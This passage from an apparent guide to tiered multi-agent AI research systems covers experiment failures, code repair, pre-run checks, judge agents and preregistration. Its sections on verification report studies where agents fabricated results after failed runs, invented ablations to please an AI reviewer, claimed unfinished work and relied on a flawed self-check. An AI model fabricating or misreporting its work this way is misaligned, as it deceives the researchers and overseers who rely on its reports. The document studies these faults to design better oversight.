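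| Memory decay | The agent retested something that had already failed | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Stagnation | The agent kept making small changes with no real effect | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments |
| Cost asymmetry | The agent ignored what an experiment would cost | No count given | 10 experiments on one unproductive idea |
| Metric fixation | The agent raised the score without asking whether it was the right one | Not applicable | None of 15 series met all three targets |

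The rows use different units, so they can't show which failure was most common. The 37% comes from the worst series alone. The fast system wasted about 35% of all its experiments on infrastructure failures, repeated tests and marginal changes combined.

In the worst series, the agent lost eleven experiments in a row before a person stepped in. All eleven failed because the evaluator couldn't process a batch ten times the usual size within its 600-second limit. A rule to pause after two identical failures would have prevented the last nine.

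Written instructions didn't prevent memory decay. The fast system's instruction file included a rule against testing 100 training epochs again, because training that long caused overfitting (the model memorizing its training data). The agent still did so at least six times, usually reasoning that the context had changed. A harness could reject any configuration with 100 epochs before it reached the GPU.

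The evidence for metric fixation is mixed. The agent split the books into ever smaller groups, which raised coherence without making the codes more useful, and the researchers had to restrict this. But no series met the targets for coherence, genre purity and group size together, and Chandran and colleagues conclude that these targets conflict. If so, an agent that questioned its metric might not have met them either.

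### Why the Reviewer became the Code Fixer

The slow system originally had a Reviewer, which described the bugs it found and left the Researcher to fix them. This worked only if the Reviewer returned its comments in JSON, a structured text format, and the Researcher applied them correctly.

In one campaign, the Reviewer returned malformed JSON on 14 calls in a row. The Researcher put the same forbidden file operation back into the code six times over four experiments before any training finished.

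The Code Fixer makes the changes itself, so no other agent has to interpret its comments. On its first use, it corrected 14 bugs in one script. Four could have exhausted the GPU memory, and three were mistakes in the multi-GPU setup. The other seven were three cases of unnecessary computation, two of faulty data loading across GPUs and two errors in the evaluation code. One of the multi-GPU bugs would have left a job meant for eight GPUs running on only one for more than ten hours.

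Not all of these bugs would have ruined an experiment, since unnecessary computation only slows it down. But after the change, no further experiments failed because of failed communication between agents.

The drawback is that no agent checks the Code Fixer's changes. This matters less in the slow system, because the evaluator scores the output and the goal is just a better model. In a controlled comparison, though, a repair can make the result invalid. For example, if easy-first training runs out of memory and the Code Fixer halves its batch size, the script now works, but the two methods no longer train under the same conditions.

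A builder can keep the single-step repair and still prevent this by putting the batch size, learning rates, seeds and number of training steps in a configuration file that the Code Fixer can't edit, and having the harness reject any script that sets them elsewhere. If a repair needs a different batch size, the planner has to change it for both methods.

### What the added agents contributed

The slow system's best score rose as the team added agents:

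| Setup | Best Recall@6 | Compared with hand-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned model, after four engineer-weeks of work | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| Researcher, changing settings and architecture only | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| Researcher, rewriting the whole script | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82× |

The 6.90% is the final model's score on its best evaluation date. When Chandran and colleagues tested it on eleven dates, the mean was 6.18% (standard deviation 0.28 points), still 1.63 times the hand-tuned score. They report repeated measurements only for the final model, so differences between dates could account for part of the earlier changes in score too.

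The comparison is also observational. The team added the agents one after another during a single campaign, and each new setup could build on code and findings from the one before, so some of the gain may come from this accumulated work and not from the new agents. The team also didn't test a lone Researcher with the same total budget. In the software studies, much of the advantage disappeared in that comparison.

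Chandran and colleagues give three reasons to think the agents themselves helped. The lone Researcher stalled at 4.17%, and they report that running more experiments didn't help, although they don't give the number. The Code Fixer repaired specific bugs that would otherwise have wasted experiments. The largest gain they attribute to a single suggestion came after the Criticizer advised the Researcher to stop adjusting the model and change its input data. The Researcher built new features from books that customers buy together, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments.

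The timing suggests that the Criticizer helped, but one such case is weak evidence, and the gain in this case was only 0.50 of the 1.42 points between the last two rows. A person reading the same history might have made the same suggestion, and in the fast system people did play this role. A single agent in that system raised coherence from 0.348 to 0.691 in the first phase, and the best score was 0.735 after the researchers changed direction several times. Part of the early gain may reflect the weakness in the metric, because one of the agent's changes was to enlarge the set of codes.

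The slow system also solved a problem it had not been assigned. Its embeddings covered only about 17% of the books, because the others had no purchase data. The Researcher noticed the gap during an experiment on a different question and added embeddings based on each book's text, which raised coverage 5.8-fold.

This discovery was valuable for a recommendation system, but it would have been a fault in a controlled experiment. The original purpose was to test a loss function, and the change in coverage also affected recall. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, requires changing exactly one thing per experiment, because otherwise nobody can tell which change caused the result. The code writer in the training experiment should therefore report such an idea and leave it for a separate run.

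### When a check before the run pays

The slow system checks code before running it, while the fast system runs it right away and reverts to the previous version if the code fails. Chandran and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends on the resources an experiment requires. They call this an observation from two cases, not a proven principle, but simple arithmetic supports most of it.

If an experiment in the slow system takes 14 hours and 18% fail, failures waste an average of about 2.5 hours per planned experiment (0.18 × 14 hours). If one in the fast system takes half an hour and 37% fail, the average is about 11 minutes (0.37 × 30 minutes). The slow system therefore wastes far more time per planned experiment, even though it fails less often.

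Let *p* be the chance that an experiment fails, *d* the share of failures that a check catches, *L* the time that a failure wastes, and *k* the time the check takes. The check saves time when

p × d × L > k

Fixing the bug takes time either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The table assumes that each check catches 80% of failures:

| | Slow system | Fast system, worst series |
|---|---|---|
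| Average waste without a check | 151 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Time the check would save | 121 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Net effect of a ten-minute review | Saves 111 minutes | Loses 1 minute |
| Net effect of a one-minute dry run | Saves 120 minutes | Saves 8 minutes |

At an 18% failure rate, a ten-minute review saves time overall if experiments take longer than about 70 minutes, and a one-minute dry run does so if they take longer than about seven. The fast system could therefore benefit from a dry run, even though a full review by another agent isn't worthwhile.

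Comparing the systems by money leads to the same conclusion, by a wider margin. If an experiment in the fast system costs $1, one in the slow system costs about $760. A check that catches 80% of failures saves about $109 per experiment in the slow system and 30 cents in the fast one. A review that costs $1 in model use is clearly worth it only in the slow system.

These figures assume that a failure wastes the whole experiment. A missing import crashes the script in the first minute and wastes almost nothing, so the true savings are smaller. A job that runs on one GPU instead of eight can waste the full time, and a dry run may miss this fault because it only makes the job slower.

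Catching 80% of crashes before launch seems realistic, judging by Zhang's system. Its code agent must do a short dry run of the script before each launch, typically two training steps. This stopped 18% of planned experiments, mostly because of mismatched data shapes, missing imports or inconsistent settings. Fewer than 3% of those that went ahead crashed later. If all the stopped experiments would have crashed, the dry run caught more than 85% of crashes. The dry run can't show whether the remaining experiments tested what they were supposed to.

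*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that trains each new model for 30 steps on one GPU before the model can use several. During this check, the loss must fall and the numbers must stay stable. The system also looks for outputs that barely vary and a suspiciously low initial loss. An untrained classifier with ten equally likely classes should start with a loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so an initial loss near zero suggests an error in the calculation.

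At LinkedIn, 92 of 115 attempts completed code generation and full training, and 77 of those 92 produced models that met the quality requirements. These results weren't compared with attempts that skipped the 30-step check, so they don't show how much the check helped. An engineer also reviewed the code before full training.

Preparation can take longer than training. In the LinkedIn figures, writing and repairing the code took a median of 6.3 hours, while a successful training job took 33 minutes. Checking took up less than half of the preparation time. A builder who wants faster results from such a system should try to shorten preparation before trying to reduce GPU time.

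### When undoing afterwards is enough

Reverting to the previous version works well for short experiments that fail visibly. In one series, the fast system reverted automatically in 4 of 21 experiments, after the agent's changes made them run out of memory. Each failure set the work back only a little, and the agent could try risky ideas without waiting for approval.

The experiment also has to leave everything else unchanged. If the new script overwrites a dataset, restoring the old script won't bring the data back. So each attempt needs its own working copy and output folder, with read-only access to shared data.

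The system may abandon a good idea because of a simple bug. *The Agentic Researcher* describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method didn't scale. The actual cause was one large matrix that the code didn't need to store. After the agent replaced it, the method clearly beat the baseline.

Repairing the failed version avoids this loss. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), where experiments take about 3 to 10 minutes, the system sends the full error record from a failed experiment to a language model, which diagnoses the cause and proposes a small fix. The experiment then goes back in the queue. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) adds a rule for when to give up. The agent must classify every failure as a fixable engineering problem, a sound idea with a broken implementation, or a dead end, and it can choose "dead end" only if it can explain why the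 idea can't work.

Repairing code or undoing changes does not help with a bug that raises the score. A system that keeps every improvement will keep the bug, and later experiments will build on it. This could have happened with the batch normalization in Jr. AI Scientist, and the fast system's agent did raise coherence with groups that were too small to be useful. Both experiments were easy to repeat, but a higher score does not trigger an undo. Systems need to check whether results are valid, whether runs are easy or hard to repeat.

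In the training experiment, each classifier takes only half an hour to train, so repeating one run is easy. But run_all.py launches 22 of them, and a fault that affects every run can waste 11 hours. The harness should therefore run the entry script in dry-run mode first, then start the real runs one at a time and save each result as it arrives. If a run crashes, the code writer can repair the script and continue from that run. If the repair changes how the classifiers train, the harness has to discard the earlier results and start both methods again.

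## Checking what a subagent says it has done

After the last training run, the code writer reports that the work is done. The planner saw none of it, and the code writer may be wrong without knowing it. Checking the report means answering four separate questions, each of which needs a different kind of check:

| Question | Means of checking | Example of a fault it finds | Example of a fault it misses |
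|---|---|---|---|
| Does the file exist? | File inspection by ordinary code | One of the 22 training logs is missing | The log belongs to a different run |
| Does the code run? | Tests, a dry run or a full rerun | run_all.py crashes when it reads the chosen learning rates | order.py ranks the images from hardest to easiest |
| Does it implement the method asked for? | Comparison with reference code, metamorphic tests, a judge agent that reads the code | The reversed ranking | Unequal tuning, if the brief never asked for equal tuning |
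| Does the experiment support the claim? | An evaluator, a rerun with new seeds, a human expert | The gain disappears with new seeds | A flaw that nobody thought to look for |

A result can pass one check and fail the next. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited repositories written by AutoSOTA, an automated research system. One repository had a file with the right name for its trained model, but the file contained a web page. Trying to load the model would reveal this error, which a check of the filename would miss.

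Shen and colleagues could audit only 96 of the 188 repositories, mostly because the others lacked datasets or trained models. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers for 33 of the 96. But in eight of those 33, the code didn't match what the report described, so all eight would have passed a check that only reran the code. Their auditing tool, ReAgent, caught seven of the eight by comparing the code with the report.

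Ordinary code, without a model, is enough to answer the first two questions and part of the third. The checklist in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) covers whether every function named in a report exists, whether the stated settings match the code, and whether the reported values match the raw result files. A script can check much of this, so the judge agent can concentrate on faults that can't be found without understanding the experiment.

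### How agents misreport experiments

*RIDAR* (2026), which describes an auditing system for research agents, distinguishes several kinds of false report. A result is fabricated if no record shows that the work was done. Work is misreported if it was done but the records contradict the description. A claim is overstated if it goes beyond the records, which neither support nor contradict it.

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code run experiments for ten machine learning projects. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Typically, an experiment failed to run and the agent made up plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions forbade this. With only ten projects, the true rate of fabrication could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model.

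Miyai and colleagues found that feedback can also cause fabrication. When an AI reviewer said a paper had too few ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a method at a time), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results helped less than giving it a complete, structured summary of the real ones. Even with the summary, the final papers described side experiments that were never run. In a tiered system, a judge agent's request for more evidence should therefore go to an agent that can run the experiment, because an agent that can only edit the text could meet the request only by inventing results.

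A larger test in 2026 covered newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine AI agents 15 scientific papers each, some of them not yet published, with a follow-up question from a scientist who had usually worked on the original. The agents ran the experiments and wrote 135 follow-up papers. A model judge then checked each paper against its code and logs, and 114 failed the integrity check:

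| Fault | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The code contains fixed results presented as computed | 2 |

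The standard was strict, because a single failed criterion was enough to fail a paper. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six models' papers passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. All nine models ran as general coding agents, so the failure rate may be different for a tiered research system.

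Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labeled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand and found that 53 were results the proper records didn't support. Only six had no source in the agent's files. The other 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation reported as a mean, a baseline's score credited to the new method, or one run's result presented as an average. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are of this kind.

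*MLR-Bench* and *Into the Unknown* used different tasks and criteria, so they can't establish a trend. But the newer evidence suggests that checking only for invented data will miss most false numbers. In the training experiment, for example, the 91.2% could appear in the logs as the validation accuracy of the best tuning run, but the subagent could falsely report it as the mean test accuracy of five new classifiers.

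### InfiAgent's judge agent

Yu and colleagues give their judge agent the original instructions and the result of the work, and ask it to answer "success" or "error". The judge has to investigate with its tools, for example by opening a file that the other agent claims to have written. If the work fails, the judge must explain which parts are wrong and which files to keep or delete. This is better than accepting the report unread, but the prompt mostly covers the first of the four questions.

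Its top priority is correct file names and format. File names matter when agents find each other's work by path, because one misnamed script can break every script that imports it.

The prompt's ban on extra checks prevents the judge from rejecting work over things that weren't part of the task, such as whether a LaTeX file compiles to a PDF when nobody asked for one. But the ban also covers checks for conditions that the brief left out, such as equal tuning.

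The instructions about running code conflict:

- The judge should try to run Python files whenever they have an entry point.
- It must never verify by "programming methods" and may only read.
- All functions in a code task must pass tests, or the verdict is "error".
- It must not carry out the original instructions, only verify the result.

One judge could reasonably rerun every script and another run none, and both would return the same one-word verdict. The same model might even choose differently from one call to the next. A clearer rule would require the judge to run the small test named in the design file, on a copy of the workspace, and forbid it from starting a full experiment. The judge should also have to list the commands it ran, to show whether its verdict was based only on reading.

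The code builder calls the judge as a tool, so the agent under review may also write the judge's brief. Unless the harness adds the original instructions, the judge receives only the code builder's version of them, which may omit any condition that the code builder misunderstood.

The code builder also has no instructions for what to do if the judge rejects its work. Its prompt instructs it to call the judge for final verification and then end, without running or writing anything else. The planner's instructions stop at final verification too. An agent may still respond sensibly to an "error" verdict, but these prompts don't require a repair.

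Both problems disappear if the harness calls the judge itself. The harness can attach the original brief, leave out the code builder's opinion of its own work, and send the verdict to both the calling agent and the code builder. *RECLAIM* (2026) describes a similar precaution at a reproduction challenge held with ICML, a machine learning conference. The organizers told their model judge to treat the agents' self-assessments as untrusted, and they rechecked every claim that a paper had been disproved.

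### The two-level audit and its quality score

The judge belongs to what Yu and colleagues call the execution level of a two-level audit. At this level, the system also keeps a running quality score, *Q*, for each agent and updates it after each output:

new Q = α × old Q + (1 − α) × validate(output)

The weight α sets how much the agent's history counts. Suppose α is 0.9, a pass counts as 1, and a failure counts as 0. If an agent with a score of 0.8 fails a check, its new score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, and it needs four passes in a row to get back above 0.8. If it had passed, its score would have risen to 0.82.

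The paper leaves most of this mechanism undefined. It doesn't specify what validate() checks, whether the judge supplies the answer, or whether partial credit is possible. It also gives no value for α, no starting score, and no rule for what the system does when a score falls. The numbers in the example above are therefore only illustrative.

Even with these details filled in, the score would describe an agent's past record, not its current output. An agent with a score of 0.95 can still return a wrong result, and the calling agent can't tell from the score. If validate() is the judge's verdict, the score rises each time the judge misses a fault. The score could still help in choosing which agents to check more closely, if some of the checks behind it don't depend on the judge.

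The system level of the audit consists of built-in review mechanisms and summaries of past work. The summaries save tokens, but a summary based on a false report repeats its false claims. Yu and colleagues write that the two levels together keep errors from spreading. Their benchmark scores are for the whole system, so they don't measure how much the audit contributes.

### What a judge adds to a chain of scripts

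Checking each script is attractive because small chances of error add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs ten scripts and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

If a judge catches 80% of the faults and the code writer repairs those, the chance of a fault in each script falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that all ten scripts are right rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

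This assumes that the judge is equally likely to catch any fault. In practice, the writer and the judge may share blind spots, because they run on the same model or work from the same mistaken brief. In the next table, the judge can never see some of the faults and catches 80% of the rest:

| Share of faults the judge can't see | Faulty scripts after repair | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
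| None | 1% | 90% |
| A quarter | 2% | 82% |
| Half | 3% | 74% |
| Three quarters | 4% | 66% |
| All | 5% | 60% |

Adding a second judge with the same blind spots helps little. If neither judge can detect half the faults, the second raises the chance that accepted work is correct from 74% to only 77%, even if it catches 80% of the detectable faults that the first missed. A different kind of check that catches 80% of all remaining faults, such as a good test suite, would raise that chance to 94%.

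Lee and colleagues describe a blind spot that can arise with only one agent. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of models at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run was complete, using the launch script as the list of expected runs. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this program in later reviews. In the training experiment, the harness can avoid the same mistake by building its list of 22 expected runs from the brief instead of from run_all.py.

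Repeating a judge's grading doesn't reveal its consistent errors either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers from *Into the Unknown*, using the same criteria as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra. When a judge graded the same paper more than once, its verdicts matched on at least 93% of the criteria, but the two judges agreed with each other on only 82%. Claude passed 12 of the papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. This shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate, though it can't show which judge was right, because nobody graded these 30 papers by hand.

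The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Ten scripts contain 0.5 faults on average, and the judge catches 0.4. If it rejects 10% of the correct scripts, it sends back another 0.95, so about seven in ten rejections would be mistaken. Each unnecessary repair could introduce a new fault.

### How well automatic checks find the faults

Shen and colleagues measured both missed faults and false alarms. By their manual audit, 28 of the 96 repositories contained code or settings that didn't match the report. They then tested three automatic auditors, all running on GPT-5.4. The counts below follow from the accuracy and recall that they report:

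| Auditor | Flagged, of 28 faulty repositories | Flagged, of 68 sound repositories |
|---|---|---|
| An existing audit method, without running code | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

The first auditor found every fault by flagging nearly everything, so a warning from it is little evidence of a fault. Its designers built it for a different purpose, so this isn't a fair test of their method. Codex missed nine faulty repositories and rejected most of the sound ones.

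ReAgent did much better with the same model. It turns each claim into a record of the dataset, metric, settings and reported result, then looks for the code that corresponds to each entry. A second agent runs the experiments and may fix file paths or software versions but not change the method. Even so, 16 of ReAgent's 39 warnings were wrong, so a person or a second kind of check should confirm a fault before anyone rewrites the code.

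For checking individual numbers, the obvious method is to search for the value in the result files. This fails because so many false numbers are real values from the wrong run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared it with two other methods on 211 numbers that they had labeled by hand:

| Method | Accepted, of 158 supported numbers | Accepted, of 53 unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 158 | 50 |
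| Claude Opus 5.5 as verifier | About 150 | 19 |
| Their checker, which uses no model | 78 | 7 |

Their checker looks for the value and then compares the words around it in the paper with the labels around it in the file. For example, it accepted a paper's entropy of 0.8749 bits because a result file had the value 0.87487 under a label containing the words "entropy" and "bits". It rejected a reported error of 0.1000, although that number appeared 24 times in the agent's files, because the best match was a configuration setting. To rule out coincidences, it also tries ten slightly different values and accepts the original only if it matches better than all of them.

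A number that the checker can't confirm may still be correct. In a separate sample that the researchers kept for the final test, 19 of the 31 unconfirmed numbers were supported. The two better methods work best together. Of the 129 numbers not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct. A harness could therefore automatically accept numbers that both methods accept and send the rest to a person, with the model's opinion attached.

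A judge also needs access to the files. Miyai and colleagues note that AI reviewers which read only the paper cannot tell when an ablation study was never run. Their generated papers with the highest review scores contained more false numbers and claims than a lower-scoring paper that Miyai and colleagues preferred. The judge in *MLR-Bench* could open the code and logs, and it found more fabricated results than human experts who mainly read the papers. It gave the papers an average soundness score of 3.73 out of 10, while the humans gave them 4.42.

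Chen and colleagues also report that their judge's scores differed from human scores no more than two humans' scores differed from each other. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) cautions that finding no significant difference doesn't establish equivalence. Matching human scores is also the wrong target for checking a subagent's work, since a human who reads only the paper can miss the same fabrication. Sourati and colleagues came closer to what a builder needs to know by measuring how often their judge approved wrong answers, which was 87% of the time when the answers came from careful models.

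### Fixing the criteria before the run

After seeing the results, a judge or the agent that ran the experiment can adjust the criteria to fit them. Two recent systems reduce this risk by writing down the criteria in advance, a practice called preregistration.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes an idea and another tests it. The first agent can read past results but can't run experiments or change code. It must submit a hypothesis that an experiment could prove false, a plan, and a rubric (a list of specific criteria the work must meet). The harness rejects the submission if a field is missing. The second agent then writes and runs the code, and collects evidence for each item in the rubric.

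The system then makes two separate decisions. An idea counts as properly tested if an attempt meets the whole rubric. A program replaces the best one so far only if it passes the evaluator's correctness check and gets a higher score. An idea can therefore be properly tested and fail, which is a useful result that a system that selects only for score might discard. A program can also raise the score without meeting its rubric and still become the starting point for later work, so a builder who wants valid comparisons should also require it to meet the rubric.

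The system also checks results at other stages. Before the search begins, another judge confirms that the search evaluator and the final evaluator are independent and use different data. After the search, agents remove parts of the winning program one at a time to see which caused the improvement. When the paper is ready, an audit agent with a read-only copy of the files looks for numbers and conclusions that the data contradict.

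*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperClaw, a system that sets a standard for the result as well as the work. Before any experiment, it records the baselines, dataset, main metric and target outcome for the whole project. Each hypothesis also gets its own criteria for being supported or refuted, which the system may not loosen once it has the results.

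| | The Agentic Scientist | PaperClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the run | Hypothesis, plan and rubric | Hypothesis, criteria for support and refutation, and the project's main comparison |
| Possible outcomes | Rubric met or not; new best program or not | Supported, partially supported, refuted or inconclusive |
| Main question it answers | Did the code implement and test the idea? | Did the results support the idea? |
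| Remaining gap | A program can become the best without meeting its rubric | The paper presents the strongest supported hypotheses |

PaperClaw's four verdicts improve on InfiAgent's two, "success" and "error", which force a judge to label a weak or ambiguous result as one or the other. Suppose single runs in the training experiment have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With five runs per method, the gap between the means has to exceed about 0.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The planner could record in advance that easy-first training is supported if it leads by more than that, refuted if the baseline does, and inconclusive otherwise. A gap of 0.4 points would then be judged inconclusive, even if the code writer presented it as a success.

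Preregistration doesn't stop a system from choosing among its hypotheses after testing them. At the end of a project, PaperClaw writes its paper from the strongest set of supported hypotheses. The more hypotheses it tests, the more likely one is to succeed by luck, as with Jr. AI Scientist's repeated attempts. PaperClaw's records also include the refuted hypotheses, so the paper can and should state how many the system tested.

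The criteria also need protection from later changes. PaperClaw keeps its project plan in a document that its assistant rewrites as work continues, so anyone copying the design should have the harness save a locked copy before the first run. Instructing the assistant to save one is unlikely to be enough. The agents in *Into the Unknown* received every criterion in advance, along with a list of files to submit, such as a time-stamped plan written before the evaluation, yet 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records.

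Neither system's evidence establishes how much these rules help. Ye and colleagues had a model judge rate PaperClaw's papers, which measures how good the papers seem rather than whether the verdicts were right.

### Testing the judge

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it work with known faults, as *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) does. The researchers took 50 claims from each of several AI-written reports and corrupted some of them. An auditing agent received the claims and the research files, and labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. Ordinary code compared the labels with the list of corrupted claims, so the score didn't depend on another model's output.

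A builder can do the same with the training experiment by copying a finished run that a person has checked and planting one fault in each of several copies. They might reverse the image ranking in one copy, swap the two methods' accuracies in the report of another, and delete five of the baseline's tuning runs from a third. They should leave other copies unchanged to measure false alarms. Some faults should be ones that the brief doesn't mention, because InfiAgent's prompt would instruct the judge to ignore those.

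Twenty planted faults are enough to show that a judge is useless, but too few to measure a good judge's detection rate precisely. A judge that catches 16 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The builder should look at the four missed faults, add a fixed test for each kind where possible, and have a person check for the other kinds.

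## Passing results and keeping state between tiers

A judge agent can open the logs of all 22 training runs. If the planner did the same, it would fill its context window with text that delegation is meant to keep out. A short report keeps the planner's context small but also hides crashes and retries from the planner, which is the central trade-off in a tiered system.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such reports leave out. They had coding agents work on 37 bugs in Python projects and report after each of four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. They generated 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed. A model that read only the reports scored 52.0%, compared with 92.7% for one that read the full record. The gap was still 36 points on questions that passed two other checks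 for relevance to a supervisor.

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly, so a planner can recover most of the missing information by resuming the subagent and questioning it, if the harness has kept the session. But the planner has to know what to ask, and it has no reason to ask about a crash that the report omits.

### Messages that carry only a file address

In InfiAgent, agents leave their full results in the shared workspace and tell each other where to find them. Yu and colleagues write the message from agent *i* to agent *j* as

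M(i→j) = (addr, desc)

Here *addr* is the location of the stored result and *desc* describes it. The code writer could return "results/runs.csv" and "one row per training run" instead of the whole table, and the planner would open the file only if it needed the rows.

The published prompts turn this into a report with three fields: a status of "success" or "error", a summary that gives each file's path and description, and an error message, which agents fill in only if the final status is "error". If one of the 22 runs crashes and the code writer still calls the task a success, no field requires it to mention the crash. The planner may also read a description such as "training results, all complete" and decide that it needn't open the file.

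Each agent's context, *C*, has four parts:

C = {C_sys, C_LM, C_SM, C_ENV}

| Part | What it contains | How it stays small |
|---|---|---|
| C_sys, system prompt | The agent's standing instructions | The text is fixed |
| C_LM, long-term memory index | Compressed descriptions of the files in the workspace | The files stay on disk |
| C_SM, short-term shared memory | The agents active in the current chain of calls, with their roles | Finished branches drop out |
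| C_ENV, interaction record | Tool calls, their results and feedback | The system compresses it near a set token limit, τ |

The aim is a context *C* far shorter than the full history *H* (|C| ≪ |H|). Most of the risk is in the last part, because compression could drop the crash. The paper doesn't define the criteria for what the compression keeps.

### Rebuilding the context from files

The 2026 version of InfiAgent replaces the compressed history with a simpler rule. Yu and colleagues treat the files in the workspace as the entire long-term state of the task:

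Sₜ = Fₜ

Fₜ₊₁ = T(Fₜ, aₜ)

cₜ = g(Fₜ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁), with k = 10

The system's state at each step is the set of files in the workspace, which each action changes. Before each step, the system builds a new context from a snapshot of the workspace and the last ten actions. At intervals, it updates the plans and progress markers in the workspace. Long documents stay out of the context because a separate model call reads them and returns only the answer to a question.

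Yu and colleagues conclude that the context stays bounded however long the task runs. This holds only if the snapshot also has a size limit, because the number of files keeps growing. A list of thousands of checkpoints and logs could fill the context window again.

They also write that nothing disappears from the state, but the state includes only what the agent or the harness saved. Suppose the code writer starts each of the 22 runs with a separate action, and run 15 crashes. The code writer retries that run, starts the remaining seven, and takes three more actions to collect the scores. The crash is now eleven actions back, outside the window. If neither the agent nor the harness saved the error message, the code writer will write its report without it.

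### The 80-paper test

To test this design, Yu and colleagues gave agents a list of 80 academic papers to read, summarize and rate for relevance. They measured coverage, the number of papers whose summary contained at least one statement drawn from the paper's content. For the ablation, they replaced the file-based state with long prompts that included a compressed history.

| System | Model | Average coverage | Lowest | Highest |
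|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0 | 80 | 80 |
| InfiAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 80 | 80 |
| InfiAgent | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 | 15 | 80 |
| Without file-based state | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.7 | 11 | 77 |
| Without file-based state | Gemini 3 Flash | 21.1 | 20 | 25 |
| Without file-based state | GPT-OSS-20B | 3.2 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.1 | 11 | 80 |

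The ablation is better evidence than the comparison with Claude Code because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, commercial products may stop early to save money. File-based state helped all three models. With it, a 20-billion-parameter model covered more than twice as many papers as Sonnet 4.5 did without it, although one of the small model's runs covered only 15.

However, coverage doesn't measure the quality of the summaries. A summary with one true sentence about a paper counted as much as an excellent one, and the test didn't score the relevance ratings. The task also involved reading papers, not writing code. Each paper needs one entry and no entry depends on another, so an agent can find its place by checking which summaries exist. A script that called the model once per paper would probably reach all 80 as well. In research code, checking which files exist isn't enough, because a file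 like train.py can exist and still be wrong.

Yu and colleagues warn that later agents may build on false information that a subagent has saved to a file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed agent runs, describes a common path in which one agent forms a false belief and sends it to another, and an agent then acts on it. The median distance from the original error to the first symptom was five recorded steps.

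### Failures that the orchestrator never sees

*Lost in Delegation* tested delegation on questions that are easy to divide. Each question asked for one or more separate facts: the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates, the growth rates of four economies, or the launch years of four products. Each dataset had one version with facts from before the models' training data ended and another with facts from 2025 or 2026, which the models had to look up.

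The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four setups. In the first, the model answered without tools, and in the second, it searched the web itself. In the other two, it acted as an orchestrator that couldn't search. One of these required it to delegate every fact to subagents, while in the other it could answer from memory instead. The subagents ran on the same model as the orchestrator, started with an empty context and returned only a final answer.

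| Setup | Correct, older facts | Correct, recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |

Delegation did worse on recent facts even though it had a larger search budget. For a question with *n* facts, the single agent could run 2*n* searches, while the orchestrator could make 2*n* calls with two searches each, or 4*n* in total. Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation scored lower than the single agent in 21 and higher in 10. The largest drop was GPT-5's on recent growth rates, from 89% to 35%, but the Qwen model scored higher with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons.

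Some errors began in the brief. When a question asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with that title. The subagent returned 2015, which was right for the song but wrong for the original question. It could not notice the error because it never saw that question.

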